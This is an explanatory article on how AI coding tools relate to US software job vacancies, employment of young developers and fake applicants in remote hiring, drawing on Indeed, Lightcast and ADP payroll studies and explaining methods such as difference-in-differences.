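# AI coding tools and software hiring: job vacancies, entry-level developers and fake applicants

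## What are AI coding tools, and how is their effect on hiring measured?

AI coding tools are programs that write, edit or test software with a language model, a kind of AI that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and code. They range from assistants that finish a programmer's line to agents that carry out a whole task from an instruction. They have spread since 2021, and over the same years new software developers have found it harder to get work, at least in the United States, where most of the data come from. Economists disagree about how much of this the tools have caused, partly because they define beginners differently and compare them with different groups. Language models have also made it easier to write a convincing job application or invent an applicant, which complicates hiring for employers.

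### From finishing lines to finishing tasks

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, opened a limited preview of its Copilot tool on 29 June 2021. GitHub (2021) described it as an assistant that uses the code around the cursor to suggest whole lines or functions (blocks of code that do one job). Copilot ran on Codex, a model from the AI company OpenAI. The programmer still chose what to build and accepted or rejected each suggestion.

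When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, programmers could describe a problem in ordinary words, paste in an error message or ask what a piece of code did. The underlying technology had been advancing for years, but according to *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026), ChatGPT lowered the barriers to access. Anyone could now use a powerful model through a simple interface, and 100 million people did so within two months. This is why researchers often compare hiring before and after November 2022.

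Coding agents have been widely used since 2025. An agent reads the files in a project, makes a change, runs the program, reads any errors and tries again. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells an agent called Claude Code. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares Claude Code with chat. The median chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. People also delegated more in Claude Code than in chat when they asked for code.

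METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how much agents can do by timing skilled people on software tasks and then finding the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists this length as about 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could no longer give reliable measurements above 16 hours. The best agents of late 2026 can therefore finish many self-contained programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

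This does not mean an agent can do a developer's job for a day, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and a computer can mark them, and agents do worse on messier work. "Half the time" is an average across tasks. Among tasks near GPT-5's limit, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. METR compares its human testers to new hires who do not yet know the project, but the testers had about five years of relevant experience on average.

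### Vacancies, hires and separations

A vacancy, or job posting, is an advertised position. It shows what an employer is looking for, but not whether anyone was hired. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts a US job opening only if a specific position exists, work could start within 30 days and the employer is actively recruiting from outside (*Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note*). An online advert may meet none of these conditions. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) also raise the concern, in a study of US payroll records called *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, that generative AI may lead employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling.

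A hire is an addition to the payroll, and a separation is a departure from it for any reason, including resignation, dismissal, layoff, retirement and death. Employment is the number of people on the payroll at a given moment, so its change over a year equals hires minus separations. Dividing hires or separations by employment gives the hiring rate or the separation rate.

Suppose a company employs 100 developers. Each year 15 quit and the company hires 15 replacements. One year it hires only 5, so it ends the year with 90 developers without laying anyone off. Say the poor job market then makes people stay in their jobs, and only 10 quit the next year while the company again hires 5. Employment falls to 85, even though separations have fallen.

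When hiring slows, an age group shrinks faster than the whole company, because people also leave it by getting older. If 20 of the company's developers are aged 22 to 25, spread evenly across those ages, 5 turn 26 each year. The company must hire 5 young developers a year to keep the group at 20, and more if any resign. A hiring freeze would empty the group in four years, while the company as a whole, losing 10 to 15 developers a year, would still have 40 to 60 of its original 100.

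Payroll records can distinguish hires from separations, and so can online résumés, with some delay, but vacancy data cannot. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) count a hire when someone's LinkedIn profile shows a new employer, and a separation when a position ends and the person moves elsewhere or lists no further job. Because people update their profiles late, Hosseini and Lichtinger downloaded the data again about a year after the first download to capture late updates.

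### Who counts as junior

Brynjolfsson and colleagues identify junior workers by age, and their youngest main group is workers aged 22 to 25. Westby and colleagues study job adverts collected by the data company Lightcast and count a vacancy as junior if it asks for three years of experience or fewer. Hosseini and Lichtinger use seven seniority levels from the data company Revelio Labs and count the bottom two as junior. Revelio assigns a level to each position by averaging separate scores for the current job, the person's work history and their age. Other researchers search job titles for words such as "junior".

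These groups overlap but are not the same. A 40-year-old who has retrained as a programmer is junior by experience but not by age. A vacancy asking for three years' experience is classed as junior in the Lightcast study, though a new graduate would not qualify for it. If an employer raises the requirement in an advert from three years to four, the vacancy changes from junior to senior in the data, even if the work is the same. A payroll study would show no change until the employer hired someone older.

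Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, has sorted US job adverts in several ways. Indeed Hiring Lab (2025) counted software adverts by the words in their titles. *Experience requirements have tightened amid the tech hiring freeze* (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2025) sorted a slightly wider set of technology jobs by years of experience. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) then used software that reads each advert and classifies the duties and training it describes.

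| How Indeed sorted the adverts | Adverts covered | Junior share | Senior share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the job title | Software development, August 2025 | 2% | 30.7% |
| Years of experience requested (one or fewer; five or more) | Technology jobs that mention experience, second quarter of 2025 | 18% | 42% |
| Duties and training, read by a text classifier | Software development, first quarter of 2026 | 4.5% | 69.3% |

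The senior share of software adverts appears to more than double in a few months between the first and last rows, but almost all of that jump comes from the change of method. When Indeed applied the newer method to earlier years, it found that the senior share of technology adverts had risen by about 9 percentage points from 2019 to 2025.

How a study defines "junior" can also affect its conclusions. Researchers who used Revelio's seniority levels found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and weak junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis using age instead and still found a link to AI. They say the different definitions of junior may be one reason for the different results, along with differences in the data.

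### AI exposure scores

Few data sets record whether a worker's employer uses AI, so researchers often use the worker's occupation instead. An AI exposure score estimates the extent to which language models could do, or already do, an occupation's tasks. The task lists usually come from O*NET, a US database of what each occupation involves.

The most widely used scores come from Eloundou and colleagues, who in 2024 published ratings of how susceptible each O*NET task is to language models, made with OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Researchers combine the task ratings into one score per occupation, then typically sort occupations into five groups with the same number of occupations in each. On the dashboard that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab keeps with the payroll company ADP, software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, and home health aides are near the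 bottom. The groups differ in employment: in November 2022, the most exposed group employed 38.3% of the workers in the sample, and the least exposed employed 6.4%.

The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks to show where people actually use the model. It classifies this use as automation or augmentation. In automation, the user hands over the task, as when a developer tells Claude to fix a bug and takes the result. In augmentation, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues call complementary use, the user and the model work on the task together, as when a developer asks Claude what is causing a bug and then repairs it themselves.

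The split between automation and augmentation depends on whose use Anthropic counts. In September 2025, Anthropic found automation in 77% of business use through its programming interface and about 50% of use on its consumer website. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found a slight rise in augmentation on both. The index covers only people who use Claude, and their use doesn't mirror the US workforce. Computer and mathematical work makes up around 30% of use but 4% of US employment.

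A high score of either kind does not predict job losses, because workers who become more productive may also become more attractive to employ if there is enough demand for what they make. Both kinds also give everyone in an occupation the same score, whether a developer is 23 or 50. The score alone cannot explain why employers would treat those two developers differently, so researchers combine it with age or seniority.

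### Comparing two changes

Software hiring fell for many reasons after 2022, so a drop in junior vacancies proves little about AI. Difference-in-differences is a method for subtracting the part of a change that affected everyone. The researcher takes a group that the event should have hit, takes a comparison group that lived through the same conditions, and asks how much more the first group changed. Here are four invented numbers for vacancies in one city:

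| | Year before ChatGPT | Year after ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior developers | 200 | 120 | −40% |
| Senior developers | 300 | 225 | −25% |

Senior vacancies fell by a quarter. If junior vacancies had fallen at the same rate, there would have been 150. There were 120, so the estimated effect is a 20% reduction. Some researchers would instead report the 15-point gap between the two declines (40% and 25%), so it is worth checking which measure a headline uses.

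The estimate assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT. This can't be observed directly, but earlier data can cast doubt on it. For example, the city might have had 250 junior vacancies and 300 senior ones two years before ChatGPT. If junior vacancies then fell to 200 before ChatGPT's release while senior vacancies stayed at 300, junior vacancies were already 20% below the number needed to keep pace with senior ones. The same 20% shortfall a year after the release may just continue that trend, in which case the estimated effect of ChatGPT shrinks to nothing. Economists call such an earlier divergence a pre-trend. Westby and colleagues look for one by comparing junior and senior vacancies month by month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report one around the pandemic in their payroll data.

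Even with a clean pre-trend, the method measures only a gap, which can open because employers want fewer juniors or because they want more seniors. The dates matter too. Westby and colleagues base their main estimate on the twelve months on either side of November 2022. As they acknowledge, Copilot was already on sale or in preview throughout their "before" period. Their "after" period ends well before coding agents arrived, so the estimate concerns the early effect of chatbots and doesn't measure how agents affect hiring.

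### How a company hires a remote developer

Language models have also disrupted the process between advertising a vacancy and hiring someone. The details vary by company, but hiring for a remote job generally follows these steps. The applicant sends a résumé, and often a cover letter, through a website. A recruiter or filtering software screens the applications, sometimes with a short call or an online coding test. Engineers then interview the remaining candidates by video, one or more times, asking them to solve problems and explain past work. The employer makes an offer and orders a background check, which may cover identity documents, previous jobs and criminal records. The last step is onboarding, when the company ships a laptop and opens accounts that give the new developer access to its code.

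Most of these steps test an applicant's ability rather than their identity. In an office, colleagues would notice if the person who started work was not the person who was interviewed. A remote employer has to check this deliberately. A background check does not do this, because it can confirm that a named person has a clean record without confirming that the applicant is that person.

Employers face three kinds of deception, which call for different remedies. The mildest is the exaggerated résumé, in which a real person applies under their own name but claims skills or experience they lack. A good interview can expose this, though less easily if the candidate is reading answers from an AI tool off screen. The second is the stand-in, in which someone more capable takes the interview and the applicant then does the job. The applicant's name and background check may both be genuine, so the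 employer has to compare the person it interviewed with the person who logs in. The most serious is the false identity, which may be invented or stolen. A stolen identity can be harder to detect than an invented one, because the background check may find the real owner's degree, employment history and clean record.

The term "fake applicant" covers stand-ins and applicants with false or stolen identities, but not real applicants who exaggerate their qualifications. Surveys and news reports often don't separate the two groups, and a count that includes exaggerated résumés will be far larger than one that includes only impostors.

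## What has happened to software vacancies, and who are they for?

In February 2022, US employers were advertising more than twice as many software jobs as two years earlier. By May 2025 the number had fallen by almost three quarters. It has grown since but remains below its pre-pandemic level, and most of the adverts are for experienced developers.

### The peak, the fall and the partial recovery

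The most widely used measure of software vacancies is Indeed's daily index of job adverts. The index for software adverts on Indeed's US site equals 100 on 1 February 2020, just before the pandemic, so a reading of 80 means 20% fewer adverts than on that day. Each reading is a seasonally adjusted seven-day average, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *job postings tracker*.

The index peaked on 28 February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to *Good Night, and Good Luck* (Pallas, 2026), a blog post based on Indeed's public data. By the time of the release, the index had already fallen 39% from its peak, which was 53% of its total decline. AI may have affected software vacancies later, but it cannot explain this part of the decline, which coincided with rising interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

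The most recent figures come from Boot.dev's *Learning to Code in 2026*, last updated on 16 November. Boot.dev sells programming courses and so benefits from good news about developer jobs, as the author admits, but the data is from Indeed.

| Date | Software adverts (1 February 2020 = 100) | Difference from February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2022 (peak) | 233.8 | +134% |
| 30 November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | about 143 | +43% |
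| 7 February 2025 | 66.0 | −34% |
| 17 May 2025 (lowest point) | 61.1 | −39% |
| 23 January 2026 | 68.2 | −32% |
| 27 February 2026 | 71.0 | −29% |
| June 2026 | about 72.5 | −27.5% |
| October 2026 (average) | 79.4 | −21% |
| Latest reading, mid-November 2026 | 81.6 | −18% |

These readings come from different releases, and Indeed revises its past data. In November 2024 it changed its seasonal adjustment method and recalculated the whole series. Differences of a point or so between rows therefore mean little.

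Indeed Hiring Lab's *2025 Q4 US Tech Labor Market Update* (2026) put software adverts just 0.8% higher on 23 January 2026 than a year before. In between, the index fell to its lowest point and then recovered. Adverts for other technology jobs fell over the same year, by 10.1% in data and analytics, 13.5% in IT infrastructure and support, and 14.3% in IT systems.

Estimates of the recovery in software vacancies differ because they cover different periods. Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Snapshot* (2026) found growth of 14% over the year to April 2026. In July, Indeed Hiring Lab reported growth of almost 15% since late February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, while adverts for all occupations fell by 7%. Boot.dev counted from the lowest point in May 2025 and found a rise of 33% by November. Software adverts kept falling for almost three months after Claude Code's launch, so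 measuring from that date can give the false impression that the recovery began with the arrival of coding agents.

The choice of baseline matters even more. By November 2026 the index had regained about half of its loss since February 2020, but only about an eighth of its loss since the 2022 peak. The peak is a poor standard for a normal market, and February 2020 is a better one, but the labour force has grown since then. Sneha Puri, an Indeed economist quoted by S&P Global on the figures for all occupations, says the US has nearly 6.2 million more workers than before the pandemic, so the same number of adverts has to serve more people. Software adverts are at 82% of their February 2020 level, and because of this growth the number per worker in the whole economy is lower still.

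The pattern is similar in other rich countries. In *Software job postings across countries*, Poleg used the same Indeed data up to 21 August 2026 and found software adverts below their February 2020 level in most of the countries he selected, with Australia the notable exception. Indeed Hiring Lab found in July that software's share of all adverts had been rising in most large developed economies since 2025, but not in Germany or France. That share can rise even when the number of software adverts falls, if other adverts fall faster.

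### Most of the vacancies are for experienced developers

A text classifier labelled 69.3% of Indeed's software adverts in early 2026 as senior, about 26% as mid-level and 4.5% as entry-level. Indeed Hiring Lab associates the senior label with five or more years of experience, the mid-level label with two to four, and the entry-level label with one or none. Someone straight out of university could therefore expect only the entry-level adverts to suit them.

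The shortage of entry-level adverts is older than AI coding tools. Between 2019 and 2025, the senior share of technology adverts rose by 9 points, while the mid-level share fell by 7.7 points and the entry-level share, already low, fell by just over one point. Indeed's economists note that even a small change in such a small share could matter a lot to people trying to enter the field. Still, the adverts seem to have shifted away from developers with two to four years of experience, who are often looking for their second job, more than from complete beginners.

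Senior roles made up 71% of the increase in software adverts between May 2025 and May 2026, so Indeed also describes the recent recovery as concentrated in senior work. But senior roles already made up about 69% of software adverts. If Indeed used the same classifier for both figures, senior adverts grew only slightly faster than the rest, and the recovery barely changed the senior share of adverts. Either way, most of the additional jobs are out of reach for beginners.

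Jobs with AI in the title made up 37% of the increase, and many of these are presumably among the senior roles too. Adverts in data and analytics were still falling as software adverts levelled off, so some employers may have retitled data jobs as AI engineering jobs, which Indeed would then put in a different category. Indeed's figures don't show how often this has happened.

Figures for the whole economy differ from those for software, though news reports sometimes mix the two. Across all US occupations, Indeed classed 46% of adverts as entry-level and about 14% as senior in 2026. Between January 2025 and May 2026, senior adverts rose by 13.5% while entry-level adverts fell by about 6%. A later joint report from Indeed and the jobs site Glassdoor, summarised in Chinese in Eastmoney's *美国职位发布数量回升 劳动力市场重现活跃迹象* (2026), put senior adverts 19.2% above their January 2025 level and entry-level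 and mid-level adverts each about 4% below it. Most entry-level jobs in these totals are in work such as home care, retail and food service, so the totals are a poor guide to a computer science graduate's chances.

### Junior and senior adverts around the release of ChatGPT

Indeed's index combines software adverts of every level, so it can't show whether junior jobs fell faster than senior ones after ChatGPT appeared. Westby and colleagues examined this with Lightcast's US job adverts, which come from more than 50,000 online sources. Their full data set holds about 5.7 million software adverts from January 2019 to March 2025. The main analysis compares junior adverts (three years of experience or fewer) with senior ones, using 575,397 adverts from the year before and the year after November 2022.

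They first sorted the adverts into 54,456 groups. Each group contains the adverts for one job title, in one metropolitan area, in one month, at one of the two experience levels. They then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is:

ln(vacancies) = α + δ × Junior + θ × (After × Junior) + month effects + controls

"Junior" equals 1 for junior groups and 0 for senior ones, and "After" equals 1 from November 2022 onwards. The coefficient δ measures the usual gap between junior and senior vacancies. The month effects account for anything that affected both levels alike in a given month, such as a general slowdown in hiring. The coefficient θ measures how much more junior vacancies changed from November 2022 than senior ones did. This is the difference-in-differences method, and the equation uses logarithms so that θ measures a proportional change.

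With the full set of controls, θ was −0.154, which means junior vacancies fell by about 14% relative to senior ones (e^−0.154 ≈ 0.857). The standard error of 0.028 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 19% for the fall. Across five versions of the regression, θ ranged from −0.151 to −0.167.

The fall shared by junior and senior adverts was much larger than the difference between them. Westby and colleagues' summary statistics imply approximate counts for October 2022 and October 2023, in areas with at least five adverts for a given job title. Senior adverts fell 57%, from about 22,600 to 9,600, and junior adverts fell 70%, from about 9,200 to 2,700. If junior adverts had fallen only as fast as senior ones, about 5,300 of the 6,400 lost junior adverts would still have gone. The difference between juniors and seniors accounts for the other fifth or so.

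On these raw counts, junior adverts fell by about 30% relative to senior ones, twice the regression estimate. The raw counts compare one month near the end of the study with one just before ChatGPT, while the regression averages over the year. The regression also appears to weight each group of adverts equally, regardless of size. It leaves out places that stopped advertising junior jobs altogether, because zero has no logarithm, and this would make its estimate of the fall too small.

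Westby and colleagues then tested whether the change was specific to software by adding other computing and mathematical occupations to the regression. Junior vacancies in those occupations fell by 14 to 15% relative to senior ones, and the junior-senior gap widened by a further 11 to 13% in software. The broader fall across computing could still be due to AI, since the comparison includes occupations such as data science that also use language models, but it could equally be due to a technology slump that hits juniors hardest.

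Adding the two effects gives a relative fall of about 25% in junior software vacancies, compared with 14% in the first regression. Both regressions describe the same software market, so the size of the effect is less certain than the small spread of the first five estimates suggests.

Mechanical engineers provide a further comparison, because they have similar education and pay to software developers but their work is less exposed to language models. The balance between junior and senior adverts for mechanical engineers showed no clear break around November 2022. This makes an economy-wide preference for experience a less likely explanation for the change in software adverts. It is weaker evidence against a cause within the technology industry, because mechanical engineering had not had the same hiring boom and so had less of a slump afterwards. The monthly estimates are also noisy, so a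 small effect could go undetected.

The fall was about 20% at the largest fifth of firms and 13% at the rest. Westby and colleagues see this as consistent with an effect of AI, because large firms have more money and staff for trying new tools. But large technology firms also hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterwards, so the pattern fits both explanations. The results by industry are harder to interpret. The effect was strong in industries that advertise many software jobs, such as information and professional services, and in some that advertise very few, such as accommodation and food services, but weak in those in between.

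### Is the break too early?

Westby and colleagues tracked the gap between junior and senior vacancies month by month. They start their "after" period in November 2022, although ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month, and found that the gap began to widen almost at once. For AI to have caused the earliest part of the change, employers would have had to try the chatbot, decide they needed fewer juniors and change their adverts within weeks.

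Westby and colleagues argue that employers would change adverts first, since editing a requirement is quicker and cheaper than reorganising a team. That makes a fast response possible, but it doesn't explain why employers would have been confident so soon about what the tool could do, especially when developers mostly used chatbots for examples and suggestions and checked the output themselves. Some employers may have acted on expectations, and others may already have been cutting junior hiring for reasons unrelated to AI.

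The study's own figures show some sign of the second. Westby and colleagues report that the monthly estimates before November 2022 stayed around zero with no clear trend. But they also write that junior vacancies started to shrink relative to senior ones in mid-2022, in every industry they studied. The rough check below uses the percentages in their appendix to give the number of junior adverts for every 100 senior ones.

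| Adverts included | October 2021 | October 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adverts in the main sample | 44 | 41 | 28 |
| Employers seen advertising the same job title in the same area both before and after November 2022 | 52 | 45 | 29 |

In the second row, the ratio fell by 15% in the year before ChatGPT and by 35% in the year after, so junior vacancies were already in relative decline. Part of the estimated effect may be a continuation of that earlier decline, though three single months are too few to establish a trend, and the earlier fall is small in the first row.

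The main comparison ends before coding agents arrived, so the 14% estimate does not cover their effect, and better tools may not have widened the gap proportionately. The rise in total software adverts since May 2025 does not contradict the estimate, because total adverts can grow while the junior share shrinks.

### More experience for the same job title

Junior adverts can become scarcer because employers advertise fewer junior job titles, or because they keep the titles and ask for more experience. Westby and colleagues found that the average experience required in software adverts rose from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 years a year later, and they split this increase of about four months into those two parts.

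An invented example shows how the split works. Suppose 70% of adverts are for software engineers, who need 4 years of experience, and 30% are for principal engineers, who need 8. The average is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2 years. A year later, software engineers make up 60% of adverts and need 4.5 years, while principal engineers make up 40% and still need 8. The average is now 5.9 years, a rise of 0.7.

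If only the requirements had changed, the average would have been 0.7 × 4.5 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.55 years, so higher requirements alone add 0.35 years. If only the mix of titles had changed, the average would have been 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.6 years, so the mix alone adds 0.40. Together these come to 0.75 years, 0.05 more than the actual rise, because the title whose requirement rose also became less common. That difference can't be assigned to either effect alone.

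In the real data, employers asking for more experience under titles they already used accounts for about 0.35 years of the increase in required experience, and the changing mix of titles accounts for about 0.01. Requirements rose substantially for ordinary titles such as "software engineer", but for principal software engineers the mix shifted towards related titles that ask for less experience.

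This result overlaps with the fall in junior vacancies, so the two are not independent evidence. If an employer raises the experience required in one advert from three years to four, the junior count falls, and the senior count and average required experience rise, even if the employer wants as many developers as before.

A higher requirement also doesn't point to AI in particular. Westby and colleagues cite earlier research, some of it by Modestino, that found employers raised their requirements when workers were plentiful and lowered them when hiring became difficult. After the 2022 boom, employers had many experienced applicants to choose from, so they could have asked for an extra four months of experience even without language models. The comparison with other occupations is meant to separate these causes, but the decomposition covers only software.

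Many adverts, including 35.7% of the software adverts in the data, state no experience requirement. Westby and colleagues leave these out of the main analysis. As a check, they trained a model to guess whether such adverts were junior or senior from their title, skills, salary and other details. It was right 74% of the time on adverts whose level was known. Adding its guesses produced a similar jump in the ratio of senior to junior adverts after November 2022, so the result probably doesn't come from employers leaving out experience requirements.

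### Which skills employers ask juniors for

Between October 2022 and October 2024, the number of junior software adverts asking for at least one AI or machine-learning skill fell from 1,915 to 1,029, or 46%. Senior adverts asking for such skills fell from 4,338 to 3,934, or 9%. If AI had created a new kind of junior specialist, junior adverts asking for AI skills should have held up better than others, but they did not. Westby and colleagues' text gives the falls as 86.1% and 10.3% because it divides them by the later counts instead of the earlier ones.

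The list of 110 AI skills is mostly tools and methods for building machine-learning systems, such as TensorFlow and neural networks. It does not cover the ability to work well with an AI coding assistant. Employers might now be more interested in junior developers who are good at directing an agent, and these figures would not show it.

Westby and colleagues also report that the remaining junior adverts shifted towards general skills such as communication, problem solving and attention to detail, though the evidence for this is weaker. For each of the 100 most common skills, they calculated the junior share of software adverts that named it. They fitted a straight line to the monthly shares from October 2021 to October 2022, extended it to November 2023 and compared the forecast with the actual share.

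| Skill named in the advert | Forecast junior share | Actual junior share | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal communication | 0% | 20.9% | +20.9 |
| Problem solving | 13.1% | 16.7% | +3.6 |
| Programming languages | 16.8% | 19.0% | +2.2 |
| Detail oriented | 23.2% | 25.2% | +2.0 |
| Artificial intelligence | 27.8% | 14.3% | −13.5 |
| Machine learning | 33.5% | 16.8% | −16.7 |

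The caption describes these figures as the share of junior adverts that ask for each skill, but the method in the appendix gives the share of adverts naming each skill that were for junior developers. So about one in six adverts that mentioned problem solving was for a junior developer.

The forecasts are fragile too. The largest gain, 20.9 points, comes from a straight trend line that fell so steeply that it predicted no junior adverts at all among those naming interpersonal communication. That prediction is implausible, so the gain reflects the choice of a straight line more than any change in what employers want. The other gains are only 2 to 4 points. The large falls for AI and machine learning also rely on extended trends, but they are more believable because they agree with the direct counts of adverts.

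### Why adverts can mislead

Changes in the number of adverts don't always reflect changes in employers' plans to hire. A company can recruit several developers from one advert, which may be common for graduate programmes. It can also publish an advert and hire nobody. Pallas cites an estimate from the recruitment software company Greenhouse that 18% to 22% of the postings on its platform were such "ghost jobs".

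Ghost jobs distort the trend in vacancies only if their share of adverts changes. Suppose employers have 90 real vacancies and publish 10 ghost adverts. If real vacancies stay at 90 but ghosts grow to a fifth of all adverts, the total rises from 100 to 112.5, and an index would show 12.5% growth with no additional jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that generative AI makes such adverts more common, which is a reason to be careful with the recent recovery. The comparison by Westby and colleagues is safer, because ghost adverts would bias it only if their share changed differently for junior and senior jobs.

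Slow hiring can also inflate vacancy counts. Indeed's main index counts the adverts that are live on a given day. If employers open 100 vacancies a month and fill each one in a month, about 100 adverts are live at any time. If filling them takes six weeks, the number rises to 150, although employers want no more workers. Indeed also publishes an index of adverts that are at most seven days old, which slow hiring affects less.

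Something similar may have happened in the wider economy. Yung interviewed the Indeed economist Laura Ullrich in March 2026 for *Uncertainty Dominates US Hiring Outlook*. Indeed's index for all occupations had been notably higher than the government's count of job openings for several months, and Ullrich said that employers were taking longer to hire. Neither point is specific to software, but both are reasons to check a rise in adverts against other data.

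In *State of the tech job market*, Rachitsky (2026) concluded in November that demand for engineers had stalled, based on data from the company TrueUp on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. Indeed's US software adverts were still rising at the time. The two sources cover different jobs, since Indeed's adverts include software jobs at banks, hospitals and shops, while TrueUp's figures include jobs outside the United States. Demand could be growing at American companies outside the technology industry and flat within it, but neither data set alone can confirm this.

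Adverts also rise and fall much more than employment does. Pallas compared Indeed's index with official payroll figures for computer systems design, an industry that employs many developers. Software adverts fell by around 70% from their peak, while the industry's workforce fell by only 5%, from 2.48 million in March 2023 to 2.36 million in September 2026.

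## Has employment of young developers fallen?

The US firms with the most detailed records employed about 20% fewer software developers aged 22 to 25 in September 2025 than in late 2022, while the number of older developers grew. It is less certain that the fall is as large nationwide. The monthly national survey includes too few young developers to tell, and a larger annual survey finds a much smaller change for AI-exposed occupations in general.

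### What the payroll records cover

ADP runs payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million people in the United States, about one worker in six. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first published results from ADP's records in August 2025, and a revision in August 2026 extended the results to June 2026.

They keep only firms that appear in ADP's records in every month from January 2021, so that the numbers don't change whenever ADP gains or loses a client. They leave out part-time workers, anyone aged 70 or over and anyone whose occupation they can't determine. They group the remaining 3.5 to 5 million workers a month by age and by how exposed their occupation is to AI.

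Compared with the US labour force, the sample has a larger share of workers in manufacturing, wholesale and occupations with high AI exposure, and a smaller share in shops, hotels and restaurants. Very few of its firms have fewer than ten employees. It excludes self-employed developers and companies founded after January 2021.

The sample leaves out new startups, which matters for software. If a 24-year-old leaves a bank to join a startup founded in 2023, the sample shows a loss at the bank and no gain at the startup. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar patterns when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but ADP has few small clients, so this only partly answers the concern. They also cite evidence that startups built around AI tend to be small and employ more senior people, so they are less likely to have absorbed the missing beginners.

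Keeping only firms that survived also makes job growth look stronger in the sample than in the whole economy. Employment in the sample grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, while national payroll employment grew by 3.1%.

ADP supplies the records under an agreement that keeps them private, so outside researchers cannot rerun the analysis on the original data, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes results by occupation every month. The Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, paid for part of the research. ADP belongs to the Lab's corporate affiliate programme, sponsors a separate research project there, and may review the paper to prevent the release of confidential information.

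### The 19% gap in exposed occupations

The study's headline result is that employment of 22 to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. "Exposed" here means the two most exposed fifths of occupations, and "less exposed" means the other three. Set employment in both groups at 100 in November 2022:

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
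|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths of occupations | 100 | about 89 | −11% |
| Three least exposed fifths | 100 | about 110 | +10% |

The number of young workers in exposed jobs fell by 11%, from an index of 100 to 89. If this group had grown as fast as the other, its index would have reached 110. It is therefore 19% lower than it would have been (89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81), but part of that gap comes from growth in the other group. News reports that describe the result as a 19% fall in employment are wrong.

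The exposed occupations employed about 57% of 22 to 25-year-olds in 2022. Their decline reduced the age group's total employment by about 6 percentage points, but growth in the other occupations added back about 4, so overall employment fell by 1.9%. Employment grew in every older age group, and none had a comparable gap between more and less exposed occupations. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%, so the records show no general loss of exposed jobs.

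The gap opened gradually. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘It’s not going away’* that young workers' employment in highly exposed jobs shrank by 2.8% in the year to April 2024 and by more than 4% a year after that. Richardson, ADP's chief economist, reports in the monthly bulletin *Canaries Dashboard* that it was 4.3% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, the 33rd month in a row with a fall. Employment of the same age group in the least exposed jobs had also stopped growing and was flat over that year. Richardson found that the annual fall in exposed jobs eased to 3% in July, though one month is too little to show a change of direction.

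The fall also varies by place. Employment of 22 to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. It fell by about 19% in the states with the most Claude use relative to their workforce. This pattern is consistent with an effect of AI, but these may also be the places where technology companies hired most heavily during the pandemic.

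None of these figures is specific to developers. The largest occupations in the most exposed fifth include chief executives, customer service representatives, accountants, human resources specialists and receptionists, and one category of software developer ranks seventh. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded every computer occupation, the gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths narrowed only from 19.3 to 19.0 percentage points.

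### Software developers by age

The clearest published figure for developers is in slides that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) presented at a conference in January. Using payroll records up to September 2025, they found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 20% since late 2022. This figure has no comparison group, so it should be compared with the 11% fall for young workers in all exposed occupations, not with the 19% gap. The fall for young developers was nearly twice as large, even though their figure stops nine months earlier.

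The live dashboard of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, last updated on 21 October 2026, separates developers by age:

| Age of developers | Change since November 2022 |
|---|---|
| 22 to 25 | Large decline, of more than 20% |
| Next-youngest groups | Modest declines |
| Older groups | Growth, of more than 20% at ages 41 to 49 |

The top and bottom rows differ more for developers than for most other occupations. Among stock clerks, whose work is much less exposed to language models, the dashboard shows little relationship between age and employment. Customer service representatives have a pattern like that of developers, with employment falling in the two youngest age groups and growing in the rest.

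Some of the growth among older developers comes from ageing. A developer who was 38 in November 2022 has since moved into the 41 to 49 group, and many developers of that age started their careers when the industry was growing quickly. The older groups could therefore grow without any special demand for older developers. Ageing doesn't explain the change in the youngest group, which needs new people to keep its size.

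November 2022 is also a high starting point for employment of young developers, because employers had hired heavily over the previous two years. A 20% fall from that point does not mean there are 20% fewer young developers than before the pandemic.

Because young developers are a small part of the workforce, the occupation as a whole can keep growing while their employment falls. Crane and Soto (2026) found in *AI and Coder Employment*, a US Federal Reserve paper, that the number of people of all ages in programming-heavy occupations was still rising, but much more slowly than before ChatGPT. The Decoder reports that the growth rate nearly halved and that these occupations make up about 3.7% of US workers, so the group includes more than software developers.

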